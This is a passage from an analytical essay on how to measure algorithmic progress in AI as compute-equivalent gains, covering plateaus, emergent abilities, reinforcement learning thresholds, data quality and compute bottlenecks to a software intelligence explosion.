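The experiments also leave out data, which may have contributed more than algorithms did. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he thinks algorithms have recently begun to matter more. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combined model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12× and better model recipes gave 3.7×.

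Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding them explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. The gains look less independent when measured in compute, where the combined multiplier is again smaller than the product of the separate ones. The product of 12 and 3.7 is 44, but the yearly rate that Patel and Han report for both changes together, 1.57×, compounds to only about 15 over six years.

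Unlike the gain from the transformer, the gain from better data may shrink with scale. Small models benefit from carefully filtered text because they can hold so little, while Patel and Han think large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study that found filtering loses its advantage as compute grows, until not filtering at all works best. If this pattern holds, small experiments understate the gain from a new architecture and overstate the gain from better data. Patel and Han also think the main contribution of model research was making very large runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. A comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP would miss most of this contribution.

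Post-training is even harder to classify. Forethought thinks the benefit of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds gives the training little to reward, but it knows of no measurement that relates the gain to compute. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't explain that improvement, because an existing algorithm's advantage doesn't grow unless compute does.

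There is therefore strong evidence that the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with scale at the scales tested, and fairly good evidence that it kept growing at somewhat larger scales. The evidence for how large the gain had become by 2023 is weak, and we can infer little from it about the data and post-training methods behind much of the progress since then.

### An efficiency gain and a capability gain of different sizes

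On the fitted curves, a developer who has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP could reach the same loss with about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by switching to the transformer, an efficiency gain of 340×. Spending the full 10²² FLOP on the transformer would instead lower the loss from about 3.23 to 2.68. An LSTM would need 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach that loss, so the capability gain is equivalent to about 3,200 times as much compute.

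The switch yields both an efficiency gain and a capability gain, but the capability gain is nearly ten times as large. Both are correct values of f. The efficiency gain is f at the old method's present budget, and the capability gain is f at the much larger budget the old method would need to match the new result. When the new method's curve is steeper, measuring the saving on existing models understates the gain at the frontier.

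The 3,360× appears to be a figure of the second kind, found by scaling the old method up to match the new one. For the early-style transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the published constants give a gain of about 230 from scaling the new method down and about 1,400 from scaling the LSTM up. The paper's two scale-dependent changes multiply to 1,309, which is close to the second figure. For someone who wants to reproduce an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 3,360× would therefore overstate the compute saved several times over.

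The growth of f in later years is neither kind of software gain. If the developer makes no further changes to the software and trains a transformer with ten times as much compute, the new model will probably reach a level of performance that no earlier model has reached. This is a capability gain, but it comes from more hardware, and no existing level of performance takes less compute to reach than before. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows only because the two are now compared at a larger compute budget.

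The weaker version of the equivalence, which Tucker and colleagues proved for data, still holds when the two curves have different slopes, as long as the new curve lies below the old one. If the curves cross, it holds only beyond the crossing point. A method whose curve meets the old one exactly at today's largest compute budget neither saves compute nor improves performance today, and becomes useful only when someone trains a larger model.

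A method whose advantage appears only at large scale would look like a failure in a small experiment. Josephson argues that this gives laboratories with a lot of compute a research advantage. He also reports Tom Davidson's reply that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford frontier-scale experiments. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Both could be right about a method whose scaling curve is already visibly steeper at that size, but neither argument helps with a method that shows no sign of its advantage until models are far larger.

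The 3,200-fold figure also assumes that an LSTM's loss would keep falling along the same line all the way to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

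## Abilities that more compute with the old method would not give

If the LSTM's loss levelled off at 2.75 instead, no amount of compute would bring it down to 2.68, and the transformer's capability gain would have no finite value. An old method can fail to catch up because it stops improving or because it lacks something the task requires. Even when it can catch up, no single multiplier describes a new method that helps a lot with arithmetic but not at all with translation.

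### A plateau above the target

Take an invented test on which the old method's error rate approaches 20% but never reaches it. With 10²² FLOP the error rate is 40%, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the distance to 20%. The new method has no floor. It reaches 40% with 10²¹ FLOP, and each tenfold increase halves the error rate itself. For a target error rate of e percent, the compute-equivalent gain is

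gain = (e / (e − 20))^3.32

The exponent is 1/log₁₀ 2, because each halving takes ten times the compute.

| Target error rate | Compute, old method (FLOP) | Compute, new method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10²² | 10²¹ | 10 |
| 30% | 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 38 |
| 25% | 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 210 |
| 22.5% | 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 1,500 |
| 20.1% | 4.4 × 10²⁹ | 9.8 × 10²¹ | 45 million |
| 20% | No amount suffices | 10²² | No finite value |

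When the target error falls from 22.5% to 20.1%, the gain grows 30,000-fold, although few users would notice the difference in errors. Almost all of that growth comes from the old method nearing the lowest error it can reach.

A developer who has used 10²² FLOP on the old method can get the same 40% error rate from the new method with a tenth of the compute. Using the full 10²² FLOP on the new method lowers the error rate to 20%, which the old method cannot reach with any amount of compute. The discovery therefore gives an efficiency gain of 10 and an infinite capability gain. If the two methods instead follow power laws that differ only in slope, the two gains still differ, but both are finite.

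Measurements rarely show whether the old method's error rate would plateau with more compute. Suppose its error rates are 40%, 30% and 25% at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. A curve that levels off at 20% fits all three points. A power law with no floor, drawn through the first and last points, predicts 31.6% at 10²³ FLOP, so it also fits if that measurement could be off by two percentage points. Now suppose a new method reaches 20% at 10²² FLOP. If the power law is right, the old method needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match it, an efficiency gain of about 900 times. If the curve that levels off is right, the gain is infinite because the old method never reaches 20%.

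Epoch AI's suggestion that early image classifiers might need "arbitrary amounts of compute" to match recent ones has the same problem. Epoch AI used a fitted model to chart the compute those classifiers would need, and it warns that the charts may extrapolate beyond the model's valid range.

### Missing inputs and outputs

The case for an infinite gain is stronger when we can see why the old method fails. A language model has a context window, the longest stretch of text it can take in at once. If the answer to a question depends on a sentence outside the window, more training won't help the model find it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts innovations that make long context windows possible in a separate category. FlashAttention similarly let transformers beat chance on Path-X, an image test on which earlier transformers ran out of memory or scored no better than chance.

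A model also can't learn today's date from training data collected months ago, but it can check a calendar if its developer provides one. A model that only produces text can't carry out a chemical synthesis either. In 2023, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware, and the combined system planned and ran experiments that synthesised several substances.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, discuss this system and others like it. They conclude that a compute-equivalent gain is not meaningful for these systems, because no bare language model could do the task. They suggest comparing two agent programs (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps) on the same tasks. That would give a finite number, because both programs would have the tools, but it would not measure the value of having tools.

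### Multipliers for post-training enhancements

For other techniques, Davidson and colleagues did estimate how many times more training compute would give the same improvement. They surveyed "post-training enhancements", which improve a model after its initial training, for instance by teaching it to use tools, prompting it to reason step by step, or picking the best of many answers.

They searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for a smaller model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute gave a lower bound on the gain. If the smaller model nearly matched the larger one, they used the ratio as a rough estimate. For some papers with enough data, they fitted a line relating scores to the logarithm of compute and used it to estimate the gain. When a benchmark offered several suitable pairs, they normally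 kept the one with the highest gain.

Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. It beat GPT-3, whose training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time, so its gain on those tests is more than 20. It did not improve significantly on translation, despite having a translator, so its gain there is 1.

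Most of the techniques vary as widely:

| Enhancement | A high estimate | A low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 (facts, mathematics, time) | 1 (translation) |
| Looking up similar text in a database | 43 (predicting text from Wikipedia) | About 1 (two other text collections) |
| A few worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 (a language-understanding test) | About 2 (everyday physics) |
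| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 67 (joining letters from words) | 1.2 (general knowledge) |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | 1,700 (competition mathematics) | 5 (school mathematics) |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human feedback | Over 3,900 (following instructions) | 1 (many language tests) |

Davidson and colleagues report a gain above 5× for most enhancements and above 20× for many. Epoch AI summarises this as "usually 5× to 30×". The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, though some enhancements made the model about 100 times as expensive to run.

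Several of these figures depend on which models were available for comparison. Google's PaLM family had models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, so a smaller PaLM model that beats the largest one has a gain of either about 9 or about 67. The 26 comes from comparisons within the GPT-3 family, as does the 130 that is one of the two factors in InstructGPT's 3,900. These comparisons give only lower bounds, so they can't distinguish a gain of 70 from an infinite one. Toolformer's true gain is presumably infinite on any question that depends on today's date, so "over 20" is correct but uninformative there.

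The fitted lines can instead give estimates that are too high. The estimate of 1,700 for competition mathematics comes from extending a line through PaLM's scores, and the same line gives 1.2 million when the developers also take the model's most common answer from many attempts. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and doubt that the line describes how scores scale with compute. They also point out that a gain can be high simply because extra training compute does little for the benchmark, as happens near the plateau in the invented example.

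The estimated compute gain from step-by-step reasoning depends heavily on the baseline. The higher estimates use PaLM, whose largest model had too little training data for its size, so the gain from scale was smaller than it should have been. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with another developer's models and got gains of only 1.2 to 2 times on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the gain was 0.05 times. The larger model had scored worse than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and the calculation converted an improvement into a loss of compute. The proof that efficiency and capability are one quantity assumes that more compute always gives a better system, so it does not cover this case.

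Even with perfect measurements, Toolformer's effective compute would depend on which tasks were tested. It performs like a model trained with over 3 × 10²³ FLOP on factual questions and 1.5 × 10²² FLOP on translation. On a test suite split equally between the two, its gain in effective compute would be a factor of about 4.5, averaged on a logarithmic scale. With nine factual questions for every translation, it would be about 15. Davidson and colleagues note that extra training compute tends to improve most tasks at once, while many enhancements help only in a narrow area.

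A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by defining capability for one purpose. In its forecast of a software intelligence explosion, Forethought represents capability at AI research as an "abstract scalar". This is reasonable for the forecast, but the measured rates of software progress come from language modelling, image recognition and general benchmarks, and a method's multiplier on those tasks can be very different from its multiplier on AI research.

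### Emergent abilities

Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's examples, performance stays near chance over a wide range of training compute, then rises well above chance. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On a test of truthful answers, DeepMind's Gopher models did no better than chance, except for the largest, which was trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and scored more than 20% above chance.

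Emergent abilities are evidence that the old method can catch up, because more compute did produce them. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, a test of judging what a word means in a sentence. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance when given one worked example, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that the network design or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. If someone had tested a two-way model in 2020 and found that it worked, they might have called its efficiency gain over GPT-3's design infinite, but the old design needed at most about eight times as much compute to start working.

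Researchers disagree about whether the jumps are real. Strict scoring may make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability 0.5, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 the figure is 11%, and at 0.95 it is 60%. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most reported emergence is an artefact of the choice of metric.

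Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that scored near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete. Sudden jumps also occur on tests where the model chooses between categories, so no answer can be partly correct. And they could not use the smooth loss curve to predict the scale at which the score would jump.

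If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a researcher can use a smoother metric to estimate the gain from a better method well before the old method scores above chance. But if Wei and colleagues are right, test scores give no usable compute multiplier while both methods score at chance, because any multiplier is consistent with those scores. Once the new method rises above chance, finding the gain requires knowing how much compute the old method would need to do the same, which extrapolating from small models doesn't show. The gain may well be finite, but nobody can calculate it in advance.

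Relating abilities to loss partly solves this problem. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models with the same pre-training loss do about equally well on downstream tasks, whatever their size and amount of data, and that some abilities appear once the loss falls below a threshold. If that holds generally, a better pre-training method reaches each ability at the same loss as the old method, and a compute multiplier measured on loss also applies to abilities. Wei and colleagues show a similar relation for Gopher and Chinchilla but caution that it may not last. The relation also can't cover post-training, which can greatly change what a model does without lowering its loss on ordinary text. In 2025, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* still included a section on whether emergent abilities really exist.

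Techniques can also be emergent, helping only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on instructions made models worse at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and below, where the technique's multiplier was therefore below 1, and improved them only at about 10²³ FLOP. Other researchers soon got the same kind of instruction-following from smaller models of a different design, so the threshold was specific to that combination of technique and model rather than to the ability itself.

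### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may have a threshold too. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful solutions more likely. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a problem that the model never solves gives the algorithm no successful reasoning to reinforce.

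Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one will succeed on 81% of problems. This falls to 15% if the chance is 1%, and to 0.16% if the chance is 0.01%. A weak model therefore learns almost nothing from hard problems, however good the training algorithm is.

Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Forethought reports that small models also stop improving at a much lower level than larger models with more training, though it considers this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. If this is right, Ho and Berg's tenfold gain for early reasoning models depends on the model as well as the technique, because the same training would have given GPT-2 a gain of about 1x, or almost no improvement.

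Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning, in models strong enough to benefit from it, adds abilities or makes the use of existing ones more reliable. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base models, which have had only pre-training, with versions that have also had reinforcement learning. On several mathematics benchmarks, the versions with reinforcement learning solve more problems when k is small, but the base models overtake them when k reaches the tens or hundreds.

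Reinforcement learning can make a model far more reliable on most problems while narrowing the range it can solve. Suppose a base model can solve 80 out of 100 problems, each with a 5% chance per attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of them with a 90% chance per attempt and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4 on average and the trained model 54. With a hundred attempts per problem, the base model solves about 79 and the trained model 60. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites more recent evidence for a similar view, that such training mostly activates or rearranges abilities latent in the base model.

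*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes the metric because a model given enough attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. If it has a 2% chance of guessing an answer, a hundred attempts will include at least one correct guess 87% of the time. When the paper also requires correct reasoning, reinforcement learning helps at every value of k. This is a serious objection to tests with short answers, though the result depends on how accurately someone can judge the reasoning.

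*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* accepts that standard reinforcement learning tends to stay within the base model's limits, but argues that this is because the hardest problems provide no training signal. It proposes a curriculum that organises training so that the model can start to succeed on problems it could not solve before. On this view, reinforcement learning could add abilities if developers changed the way they train with it.

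The compute-equivalent gain depends on how many attempts the user allows. With one attempt, the trained model in the example is more than 13 times as successful as its base model, which could correspond to a very large multiple of pre-training compute. With a hundred attempts, it does worse than the base model, so its multiplier is below 1. A user with a program that checks answers could choose the base model and pay for more inference, but a user without one couldn't tell which of the hundred answers was right.

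Better reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. If a task requires 20 successful steps, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes it 12% of the time. A model that succeeds at each step 5% of the time has about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of completing it, so in practice only the first model can do the task. The old method might still have caught up, though, since a larger base model might also have become reliable enough.

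### An infinite gain or a new unit

Forecasters face the same question about methods that nobody has invented yet. According to Forethought, compressing thirty years of AI progress into one would require either 30 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains or, more likely, "a major paradigm shift" that brings massive progress without much more effective compute.

A reader of the forecast objected that effective compute rises by definition whenever capability does. The reader wondered whether the gain was meant to be infinite, meaning that no amount of compute with the old method would be enough.

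One of the forecast's authors replied that the gain could be finite but differ greatly in size depending on which paradigm is used to measure it. Suppose that each doubling of compute in the new paradigm improves capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. If algorithms became 100 times more efficient as measured in the new paradigm, that would be about 6.6 doublings. Each doubling is worth three orders of magnitude of old effective compute, so the total gain would be about 20 orders of magnitude. A gain of 30 orders of magnitude would take ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement as measured in the new paradigm.

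The reply is consistent, and it amounts to an extreme case of a steeper scaling curve. It doesn't rule out the reader's other possibility, that the old method would level off before matching the new one's results. Testing probably couldn't settle which is true, because nobody could run the old method at 10⁴⁸ FLOP, twenty orders of magnitude beyond Forethought's 10²⁸-FLOP starting system.

The choice of unit has a larger effect on the forecast. One doubling of efficiency in this new paradigm would equal about ten doublings of today's effective compute, but a forecaster who kept the old conversion would count it as one. At the new rate, a hundredfold gain would exceed 16 orders of magnitude of today's effective compute, the upper end of Forethought's range for the limits of software. Forethought acknowledges that its forecast assumes compute will keep improving capability at the historical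 rate, and that this could prove too cautious if researchers find algorithms with more favourable scaling.

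## Inputs that compute cannot replace

A laboratory that halves the cost of training can use the freed compute to build a better model only if it has enough of the other inputs. A larger run needs more text and memory, and finding the next improvement takes researchers and experiments. In Cunningham and colleagues' account of AI progress, training compute and data produce capabilities, while labour, inference compute and compute for experiments produce better algorithms. If one of these inputs stays fixed, doubling effective compute can bring less than twice the benefit.

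### A fixed supply of text

Suppose the laboratory has already trained on all the useful text it can get, and its loss follows a scaling law like the one Ho and colleagues used, with one term for parameters and one for training tokens. This example ignores the irreducible loss and assumes that the two terms start out equal and that each is inversely proportional to the 0.3 power of its input. With ample text, the laboratory would split extra compute equally between a larger model and more tokens, but with no more text, it can only build a larger model. The table compares the two cases.

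| Increase in compute, text fixed | Increase that would do as much with ample text |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1.9× |
| 4× | 3.5× |
| 16× | 9× |
| 1,024× | 46× |
| Unlimited | 102× |

If compute doubles while the amount of text stays fixed, the first doubling improves the model almost as much as it would with more text, because a larger model makes up for nearly all of the missing text. But half of the original loss comes from the shortage of text, and no increase in model size removes that half. A forecaster who saw no slowdown after one or two doublings could wrongly conclude that text was not a constraint.

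Developers can also reuse text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that a model can train on the same data about four times before the benefit falls off significantly. The compute-optimal amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so four passes cover a 16-fold increase in compute. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that is about two years of growth. Strict filtering shortens that period, since the best-known filtered datasets keep only a few trillion tokens. Training models on far more text than is compute-optimal, which makes them cheap to run, shortens it too. Patel and Han say this excess reaches a factor of 100 at the frontier.

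In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that a software intelligence explosion does not need more data, because software progress achieves the same capabilities with less compute and less data. This is true of methods that get more out of each token. A method that only gets more out of each parameter still saves compute, but a laboratory that tries to use the saved compute runs into the data constraint shown in the table above.

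### Memory, bandwidth and waiting

Training also requires moving data between a chip's memory and its processors, and from one chip to another. Suppose each training step takes 60 milliseconds of arithmetic and 50 milliseconds of data movement, and the chips do both at once. A method that halves the arithmetic but moves the same amount of data shortens the step from 60 to 50 milliseconds. The gain is twofold when measured in FLOP, but training is only 1.2 times as fast. A method that halved the number of steps would make training twice as fast.

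Buying chips can similarly yield less than expected. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because of problems connecting them. If the company had doubled its chips, it would get only 1.33 times as much useful arithmetic until its engineers fixed the connections.

Memory is sometimes the only constraint that matters. Processing long texts with the original transformer took so much memory that the chips were almost idle, so more computing power would not have helped. A 2019 change to the attention step made longer texts practical but worsened the model's performance, and later changes recovered most of the loss.

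Waiting time is hard to remove by adding compute. Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so more chips can share the work within a step but can't start the next one early. Research is also sequential when one experiment determines what the next should test. Three such experiments that take two weeks each will take six weeks, however many researchers are available. If a third of a project's time is spent waiting for runs that nobody can shorten, doing everything else instantly makes the project only three times as fast.

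Growth models usually include a milder penalty for parallel work. Tadepalli raises research output to a power λ of at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies progress by 1.41, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 10. With this penalty, progress can speed up without limit as long as effort keeps growing, whereas unavoidable waiting limits how fast progress can get.

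Better software can also shorten the wait, as in Forethought's variant with shorter training runs, but a developer who uses a doubling of efficiency this way can't also use it to train a more capable model.

### The ceiling on research speed

Tom Davidson, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), considers a shortage of compute for experiments the best objection to such an explosion. Researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and once they use their chips as well as possible, adding researchers does not let them run more experiments.

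Economists describe shortages like this with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI) and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to progress.

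Choose units so that K, L and Y all equal 1 today. Keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of researchers, however clever, would make software progress at most 32 times as fast as today (0.5^(−5) = 32). The table gives the pace of progress for other values of ρ, again with equal weights.

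| ρ | σ | Twice the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 32 | No limit |

Doubling the labour has almost the same effect in every row, so a ceiling of 6 can hardly be distinguished from a ceiling of 1,000 in a study where labour only doubles. Sceptics at Epoch AI cited an estimate of σ = 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling near 6. Davidson objects that economists typically estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many orders of magnitude.

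The weights matter as much as ρ, and nobody has measured them well. Equal weights mean that, starting from today, 1% more compute and 1% more labour would each speed up research by about 0.5%. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling would be 1,024 if compute's weight were a quarter and about 4 if it were three quarters.

Several of Davidson's other replies concern the differences between a factory and a research laboratory. Estimates of ρ are higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in weeks. The economic estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median.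 Developers might also improve AI in ways that need few large experiments, and only one of these ways would have to work.

Davidson also infers ρ from the maximum speed-up that unlimited researchers could achieve. He finds a maximum below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because these researchers could optimise all the code, design better experiments and stop failing ones early. He therefore expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. This estimate rests on his judgement of the maximum, which is the point in dispute, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe it is low.

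He adds that the exact value of ρ within this range hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But according to the formula, at 1,000 times today's labour, progress is already three times as fast with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.2.

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI expects strong bottlenecks but still gives a similar outcome about a 15% chance, so the two sides disagree less about the outcome than one would expect from their arguments.

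### The size of an experiment

Davidson's most important reply for the meaning of effective compute is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the laboratory in the example sets aside 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for research, it can run 33 experiments at 1% of the size of its 10²⁵-FLOP model. After it discovers the method that halves training compute, it can run 66 experiments that produce equally good models. The supply of experiments therefore grows as software improves, so K is not fixed.

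But the laboratory's best model has improved as well. If useful experiments must be a fixed fraction of the frontier model's size, 1% of a 10²⁵-FLOP run is still 10²³ FLOP, and the laboratory can still run only 33 after a twofold gain in effective compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms raise effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

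Davidson doubts that algorithmic progress needs near-frontier experiments. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which left room for fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument if the measured progress came from research, but it is weaker if much of that progress came from running existing algorithms at larger scale. Against Davidson's view, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

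Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that keeps its costs down will use more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(K / H) = σ · ln(w / r) + constant

Here H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Fitting the equation to 27 yearly observations gives σ = 2.58. At that value, compute and labour are close substitutes, and a fixed supply of one does not put a ceiling on output.

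The second version replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the training compute of the company's models. This adds training compute to the regression, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows too.

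The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a FLOP and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, so by that measure companies were replacing people with the cheaper input. The price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages because the experiments grew so much. By that measure, companies spent more on experiments even as experiments became relatively expensive, which suggests that people could not replace them.

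Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculate the price of compute. With a different method, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which they still describe as qualitatively similar. But a σ below 1 means the inputs are complements, and with equal weights 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed".

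### Better data recorded as better algorithms

Measured software progress already includes improvements in data, but not in the other inputs. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of that progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which he says have practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. He credits Qwen3's larger training set, which contains vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions chosen to resemble what people test. The data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge thinks most of it comes from AI laboratories.

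Millidge says he offers no detailed evidence for his claim, and he proposes testing it by training old and new model recipes on old and new datasets at fixed compute. Patel and Han later ran a small version of this experiment, which gave the 12-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from model recipes between 2019 and 2025. Their oldest dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick text likely to improve a model.

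Other comparisons give data a smaller role. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that data selection contributed at most 3×, but leaves this out of its 3,360-fold total because the estimate is so uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about one six-hundredth of the cost. Using guesses chosen to multiply to 600, it suggests that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from data.

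Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. The 22,000-fold gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tries to explain is based on loss. Patel and Han had to use benchmark scores instead, because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different text. Training on text that resembles exam questions helps a model answer exam questions more than it helps it predict ordinary prose. Better data is therefore a more plausible explanation for the fast rates measured with benchmarks than for the 22,000-fold gain.

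Epoch AI notes that if efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two models' algorithms don't look that different. It thinks better data explains much of the gap. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, and Epoch AI is not convinced that better data explains the whole gap.

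### The price of data in FLOP

Patel and Han's figure of 12 means that a model trained on the 2025 text needs only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the score of a model trained on the 2019 text with 10¹⁹ FLOP. Expressing the value of better text as the compute it saves is useful for planning a training run, but it does not mean that more compute could produce the same improvement.

For a small model, extra compute could perhaps make up for having only the 2019 text. At the common ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 12 times the original compute, would need about 20 billion tokens, or a little more than two passes through OpenWebText. By about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the developer would need four passes, and beyond that the benefit of repetition falls off. Frontier runs use several hundred thousand times as much compute as that. At their scale, no realistic amount of compute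 would make up for having only the 2019 text, so the benefit of replacing that text cannot be meaningfully expressed in FLOP.

A dataset's measured value also depends on the test. The Pile, a later and much more varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText in Patel and Han's experiments. They attribute this to their benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in plain English. A company that wanted a model for reading patents would value the Pile very differently. Millidge similarly expects Llama 2 to beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008.

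Compute can produce some kinds of data. A laboratory can have a strong model write practice problems, or have it reason at length about a hard task and save its best solution. The FLOP figure for such data then measures compute that was actually used, though researchers usually leave out the stronger model's training compute, as they do with distillation. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and most of their collections were selected from the same archive of web pages. They point out that there is a limit to how much curation can improve a fixed stock of text.

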